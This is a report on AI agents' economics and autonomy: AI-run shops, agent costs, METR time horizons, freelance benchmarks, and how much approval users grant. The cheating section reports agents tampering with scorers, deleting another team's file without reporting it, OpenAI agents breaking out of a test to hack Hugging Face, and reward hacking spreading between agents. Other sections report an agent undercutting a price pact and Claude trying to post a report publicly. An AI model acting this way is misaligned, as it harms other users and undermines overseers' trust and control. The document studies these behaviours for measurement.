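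People still did a lot of the work. They stocked the shelves and delivered goods, and they approved purchases because Claudius had no way to pay suppliers. They also caught the agents' mistakes. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice.

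Andon Labs, the startup that built the shop with Anthropic, also makes a simulated version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with inventory, pricing and dishonest suppliers. A good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, and early results were far below that. In a competitive version from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Such competition is one way v falls as more agents enter a market.

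Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs had gone from vending machines to stores and cafés within about a year. Both ventures below have lost money.

Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026 with a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna had $100,000 and a three-year lease, and predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September the balance was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), quoting an SFGate reporter who visited, describes an empty shop selling paperbacks, board games and fancy soap dispensers.

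Human clerks do the physical work at the market. One of them told IEEE Spectrum that the job was almost like running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. In photos of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to remove it. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

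The other venture is a café in Stockholm that Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, has run since mid-April. Within weeks the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, but it had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had been spent on one-time setup costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026).

Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating, but it handled daily operations less well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days ordered bread too late to make sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window. Baristas make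 and serve the coffee, and an Andon employee who lives nearby handles the register and technical problems, though Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that this employee rarely comes by.

In November the café was still unprofitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Cheaper tokens alone wouldn't fix this. Ten purchases at $8 each bring in $80, which has to cover ingredients, rent and a barista's wages as well as tokens. A better record of past orders might prevent another delivery of gloves, but it wouldn't bring in customers.

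So v is well below 1 for the café and the market. But these are only two businesses, and many new shops run by people also lose money in their first months. Andon Labs set them up as experiments, in a trade where much of the work is physical, so an agent's speed helps little. An agent that writes software for paying clients would be a better test of whether agents can finance their own growth.

### Agent costs and human wages

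Even if an agent can't run a profitable business, its work may be cheaper than a person's. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart of how agents' performance rises with spending. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given time horizon by its length in human working hours, and compared the result with about $120 an hour for a software engineer.

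At their most efficient, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). Costs were much higher near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising as tasks got longer, so the longest tasks agents can do may be too expensive to be worthwhile. He considered the evidence moderate because the chart covered few models and METR had only estimated the prices for OpenAI's.

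A later analysis of METR's data on individual runs came to the opposite conclusion. On tasks near each model's 50% time horizon, successful runs typically cost about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share had not risen as models improved. Limiting agents to 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in time horizons.

The two analyses differ mainly in what they count as the cost. Ord used the spending limit an agent needs to reach a given horizon. That limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks the agent solves, which can be much longer than the horizon. The other analysis used the cost of successful runs. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29. The second method is closer to what a buyer would pay for each success, but it makes agents look less expensive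 by leaving out failed runs. Including those runs raised the costs for several models, but there was still no upward trend.

Neither figure includes the cost of checking the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, at $120, and an agent can attempt it for $3.60 with a 50% chance of success. The agent needs two attempts on average, which cost $7.20. If a person spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, checking adds $60 and brings the total to about $67. If each check takes half an hour, the total is about $127, which is more than paying the person to do the task. When agents are this cheap, the total depends far more on the cost of checking than on the price of tokens.

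An Anthropic experiment suggests how agents and human researchers can compare on a longer project. Agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and were scored on how much of the performance gap between the two models they recovered. They recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. At Ord's $120 an hour, a 40-hour week for both researchers would cost $9,600, so the agents cost nearly twice as much and recovered about four times as much of the gap. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

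METR has since proposed a measure that combines the costs of the agent's tokens, the computing power for its experiments and any human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its use on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. Agents often find the first improvements more cheaply, but their returns fall faster as spending rises. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which agents and people are equally good value, and above it people are cheaper.

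## How much can agents do on their own in tests?

METR's expenditure horizon compares agents and people by cost. METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task an agent can finish without help, regardless of cost. Length here is the time a skilled person would need.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. The tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The researchers then had agents attempt the same tasks and recorded which attempts succeeded.

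Agents usually fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls with length. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The agent then succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, a stricter figure that METR also publishes, is one hour.

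The gap between the two horizons can be much wider than that. In February 2026, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.53. If the agent had run the same risk of failure in each hour's worth of work, as in the cost table earlier, its 80% horizon would have been 4.7 hours. So agents fail a fair number of short tasks for reasons largely unrelated to length. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about nine seconds, which mainly shows that the curve is unreliable that far from the data.

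### What the number does not mean

A 14.5-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 14.5 hours. It may finish such a task in a fraction of that time, or run for days and fail. How long agents run in real use is measured separately.

A 50% success rate is also too low for deployment. Someone who gives an agent 100 tasks at its 50% horizon should expect about 50 failures, and would still have to identify them.

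METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares agents with people who have little context, such as new hires or remote contractors. An employee who knows the code and the customers may be much faster at the same task. METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score most of them. Real jobs involve other people and vaguer goals, and in METR's original study agents did worse on the messier tasks. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do a professional's day of work.

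### The November 2026 update

METR needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of the second kind. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6 still solved some of the hardest tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the estimate was "extremely noisy", Understanding AI reported.

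Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. METR's 2025 paper reported a doubling time of seven months, or growth of a little over threefold per year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

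*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes these tasks as taking about a working week, although 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days. If the newest models' curves have the same shape as Claude Opus 4.6's, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would come with an 80% horizon of about two hours. That is only a guess based on one older model.

The 27 hours also fits an earlier forecast quite well. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the guess already looked much too low (Cotra, 2026). The comparison is loose because the tasks have changed, but it is a reason not to read too much into a single new model.

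### How solid are the estimates?

The human times are a weak point. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November collection are estimates too.

In a reanalysis from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human times and recalculated everything that depends on them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could still be biased if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler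 didn't have the data to test.

Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task collection, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and an early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about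 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour, so models crossed most of the easier range between those two releases.

*How to game the METR plot* goes further, arguing that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the method. Its reasons are that with a logistic curve, one more solved task is nearly enough to keep a new model on the line, that METR mostly adds models it expects to advance the frontier, and that developers are trying to improve on these kinds of task. The last two points are reasonable, and the effects they describe probably make the trend look smoother and more general than it is. The first is overstated, because the logistic curve doesn't use release dates, so if new models stopped solving longer tasks, their horizons would stop rising.

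Overall, the evidence for rapid growth on this kind of task is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours.

### Better models or better harnesses?

Almost all of this growth appears between one model and the next, so it mainly reflects new training. It is weak evidence about output scaling, which has to be measured by comparing results from the same model.

When METR switched from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both.

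| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Differences across a row show the effect of the harness, and differences down a column the effect of the model. The largest difference across a row is a factor of about 1.5, and some of that is noise, though GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. The horizon rises 45-fold down the Inspect column. Both harnesses were competent, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse a model would do without a competent harness.

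Larger budgets don't seem to explain the trend either. In the cost analysis described earlier, limiting agents to 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in horizons.

People who work with an agent also benefit from a better model. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Runs with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that runs with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task, and the gain came from changing the model.

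### Work that is hard to check

Agents do worse when no program can score the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from the November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

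METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend yet.

Training probably explains part of the gap. Developers use reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts and strengthens the behavior that scored well. This works best when a computer can score an attempt within seconds. A research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and by then other decisions have affected the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

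The lack of an automatic check also limits output scaling. If an agent designs 250 tests of AI systems, no test suite can pick out the good ones, so someone at METR has to read all 250.

Results from real workplaces support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on those in METR's original collection, which are easier to do and to check.

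Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. Naam estimates that the 80% success horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives the same models horizons 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours.

Naam's comparison gets those longer horizons by converting scores on Epoch's index, not from METR's measurements, and the conversion seems too generous. It puts the best models at 26.7 hours with 80% success for September 1, whereas METR's own November figures reach 27 hours with only 50%. If we use the rough two-hour figure above instead, horizons in tests would be about 7 times as long as in real work at OpenAI and 13 times at Google. Some of the assigned tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.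 A gap of around tenfold would still be large, so METR's chart is too optimistic as a forecast of what agents can reliably do in an office.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that people were paid to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. An agent does the whole project, and human evaluators compare its result with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

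| When | Agent's model | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, and most of the others come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 240 projects, 2.5% is six successes and 41.3% is about 99. The standard error at 41.3% is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise.

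It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from better models. The Center for AI Safety tested its three mid-2026 models with stronger harnesses than before, so the models and harnesses changed at once. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, a setting that allows more reasoning, so budget may have contributed too. The large differences between models published at the same time suggest that the model matters most. Measuring output scaling would require running Fable 5.2 in the 2025 harness, or at several budgets in the same harness.

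The index is also some evidence that agents can improve at work a computer can't check, because people judge these projects. But a freelance project is much easier to judge than a research direction, since it usually comes with a brief and a definite product to deliver. An agent that matches a professional on 41% of projects still falls short on the rest, so a client has to inspect every delivery.

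### How often agents cheat

An agent can also appear to finish a task by cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

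The right-hand column applies each model's rate to a million runs.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | 41,000 each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 |

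The rows compare different models. The right-hand column relates to output scaling, because running a model more often multiplies its bad runs along with its good ones. If a company increases its runs of GPT-6.2 Astra from a thousand to a million, the number of cheating runs rises from about 8 to about 8,000, even though the model's cheating rate stays the same.

The 8,000 figure is only an illustration. Many everyday tasks offer less opportunity to cheat than a cheating-test scenario, which would lower the number. The low rates also come from few cases. Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times. If each scenario had only one version, there would be 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would be a single run. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 0.02% to 4.4%. Some scenarios probably had several versions, which would narrow the interval, but the difference between 0.8% and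 1.1% still means little.

Reading a million runs to find the bad ones would take about 16,700 hours at one minute per run, or roughly eight years of full-time work. A reviewer who read a random 1% would come across about 80 of the 8,000 bad runs. Some cheating also does harm before anyone reviews it. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

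How often a model cheats depends on its harness as well as its weights. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. This improvement came from changing only the harness, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more in some cases when given a stricter prompt.

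Working together can instead make agents cheat more often. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat from a teammate, 94% cheated too, although they rarely did so when working alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

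Estimates that treat a million runs as independent are unreliable if the agents share their work, because one cheat can lead to many. The number of cheats may then be far above what a test of single agents would predict. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, so a team that keeps failed attempts in a shared log for others to learn from may need to remove the cheats first.

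## How much do people let agents do alone?

An agent that can finish a day-long task in a test may still have to ask permission before running each command at work. Whoever deploys it decides how much it may do alone, usually through settings in the harness. Giving an agent more freedom can therefore raise its output without changing its model.

Suppose a task takes an agent 120 actions at 15 seconds each, or half an hour. If the agent has to ask permission before a quarter of those actions, and its user takes two minutes on average to notice and answer, the waiting adds an hour. Automatic approval would make the task three times as fast, but it would let through any mistake the user would have caught.

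Researchers measure the freedom an agent has in several ways, and each can mislead.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time between human inputs | How long the agent runs before it finishes, asks a question or someone stops it | Waiting for another system counts as running |
| Automatic approval | The share of actions or sessions that need no click from a person | A person who clicks without reading gives the agent nearly as much freedom |
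| Interruptions | How often someone stops the agent midway | More of them can mean closer watching or worse work |
| Permissions | Which files, accounts and money the agent may touch | The agent may never use most of its access |

### How long agents run between instructions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest study of these measures, covers millions of interactions. Some come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The rest come from its API, which customers use to build their own agents, and for these Anthropic analysed individual tool calls.

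A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The figure then fell somewhat. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and the new users may have given the agent smaller tasks. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that the longest turns grew longer again when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

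Two outside datasets allow a rough check. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch), on the research blog of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, analysed records from the company's clients. All the figures below are for Claude Code.

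| Source | Whose sessions | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users | 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at the January peak |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers who opted in | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| jellyfishresearch | Jellyfish's clients | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

In all three sources, nearly all turns are short and a very few last around an hour or more. Jellyfish's formula adds a minute to every turn, so its lowest possible value is one minute.

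A long turn doesn't necessarily contain much work. In a small sample of the longest runs, jellyfishresearch found an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another checked on something every ten minutes and produced nothing. Turn length can also understate the work done, since ten subagents working in parallel can do an hour's work in six minutes.

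### What changes with experience

According to Anthropic, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

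That is plausible, but the experienced users are an unusual group. The analysis of automatic approval covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. The group also excludes people who tried the agent and gave up before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

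Interruptions are only a small part of how people correct agents. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked more often than users interrupted.

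Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions. Claude classified decisions in about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In the empty-list example, the user might decide that the function should return a clear error message, while the agent decides which file to edit and which tests to run.

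Agents took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes over a hundred. They took about eight when users made most of the decisions about execution, and about 16 when agents made most of the planning decisions.

Typical novices got about five actions from each instruction, and experts got about 12, which is 140% more. Much of that difference seems to come from who the users are and what they work on. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up its five-point expertise scale added 9% to the number of actions per instruction, or about 41% from bottom to top.

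The study leaves out non-interactive use, such as runs that another program starts. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. These runs are probably among the most autonomous, so the averages may understate how much people let agents do alone.

### Could agents handle more than they get?

Anthropic concluded in February that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it called a "deployment overhang". It offered three pieces of evidence. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced sudden jumps. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, but the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted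 about 42 minutes.

The comparison with METR is the weakest. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because time horizons measure how long tasks take people. An agent working ten times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in half an hour. Users who need a better chance of success than the 50% used for time horizons also have good reason to hand over shorter tasks.

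Short turns aren't evidence that users are limiting an agent's autonomy. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the most common specific request, at 18% of prompts, was to explain existing code. Someone who asks what a function does may need only a 20-second answer, even if the agent could work alone for much longer.

The smooth growth is better evidence, but Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and users don't all switch to a new model on the same day. Both would blur any jump. Later data look less smooth. In jellyfishresearch's data, the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.7 spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range.

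The staff figures link more independence to better results, which fits the claim. But Anthropic also released better models during those months, so people may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes. Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and its users worked for Anthropic, the company that makes it.

Some overhang probably exists, since many users approve almost everything, but these data can't show how large it is. They come from one vendor and mostly concern programming, where people can test an agent's work before using it. An experiment that randomly gave some users' agents more freedom, then compared the two groups' finished work and the damage their agents caused, would be much more convincing.

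### When approval became automatic

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated classifier checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

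In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked this and prompted the user for instructions.

Anthropic made the change partly because users were approving 97% of permission prompts. They rejected 3% of individual actions but 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely. Users weren't necessarily careless in approving so many prompts, because most commands are harmless and people should approve them.

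In an experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users and may have paid less attention. Anthropic also doesn't give a false alarm rate. The comparison needs one because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless.

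A much better check can still let through more harm if agents do much more. In the experiment, 86% of dangerous commands got past a person and 11% got past auto mode. If agents working with less supervision attempted eight times as many dangerous commands, auto mode would let through about as many as a person did before.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts, so auto mode would add a check for those users. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

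Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and teams that adopt auto mode early may already have been more productive.

Independent evidence also suggests that approval is often a formality. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Reading the code doesn't replace checking the actions, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

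Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and for how long people had used agents.

How much freedom an agent gets depends more on the developer than on the activity. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in reported autonomy, and differences between activities for only 2%. Developers most often gave agents high autonomy in testing (53%) and least often in planning (34%). When the researchers asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, over half of the responses called for limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them. The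 survey relies on self-reports and its sample isn't representative, but it isn't limited to one vendor's agent.

### Ten steps, then a person

Software accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Counting tool calls exaggerates software's share of agents, because a coding task can involve hundreds of small edits while a customer-service agent may need only two or three lookups. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. That figure is an upper bound, because Claude, which classified the calls, tended to report human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer.

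People had some part in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 business agent systems in use or on trial and interviewed 20 teams. Sixty builders reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. In 68% of those systems (about 41) it takes at most ten, and in 47% (about 28) it takes fewer than five.

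Most of the interviewed teams also fix the order of their agents' steps. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it has freedom only within each step. Another agent investigates faults in live computer systems, but it can only read them and write bug reports, which engineers then review. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore without a set path, in a sandbox with strict automatic checks.

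The surveyed agents worked in 26 fields, most often technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%), and a system could count towards several fields. These figures show where the sampled agents are used, not how many organisations use them. A 2026 survey covered by IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* found that agent use was highest in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. It was 9% in service operations, 8% in marketing and sales, 7% in human resources, and 5% in areas such as legal work and corporate finance.

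Pan and colleagues gathered their data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and models have improved a lot since. Newer surveys cover human approval, with varying results. According to PPC Land's *Agentic AI is already in production*, only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which people verified 69% of agents' decisions. Both figures can be true, because a team that requires approval for a few risky actions may let the agent make many other decisions alone.

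Attitudes can also change quickly. In surveys by PYMNTS (2026), a trade publication, the share of chief product officers who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% that November. A fall that large in three months may partly reflect differences between the samples, and officers who are willing to grant autonomy may not have done so yet.

### Agents with access to inboxes and wallets

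Consumer agents now have access to accounts that hold people's money and private messages. Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps* (2026) says it can send emails and make payments through other apps. OpenAI launched a rival, Dots, the same month. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) adds that Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager.

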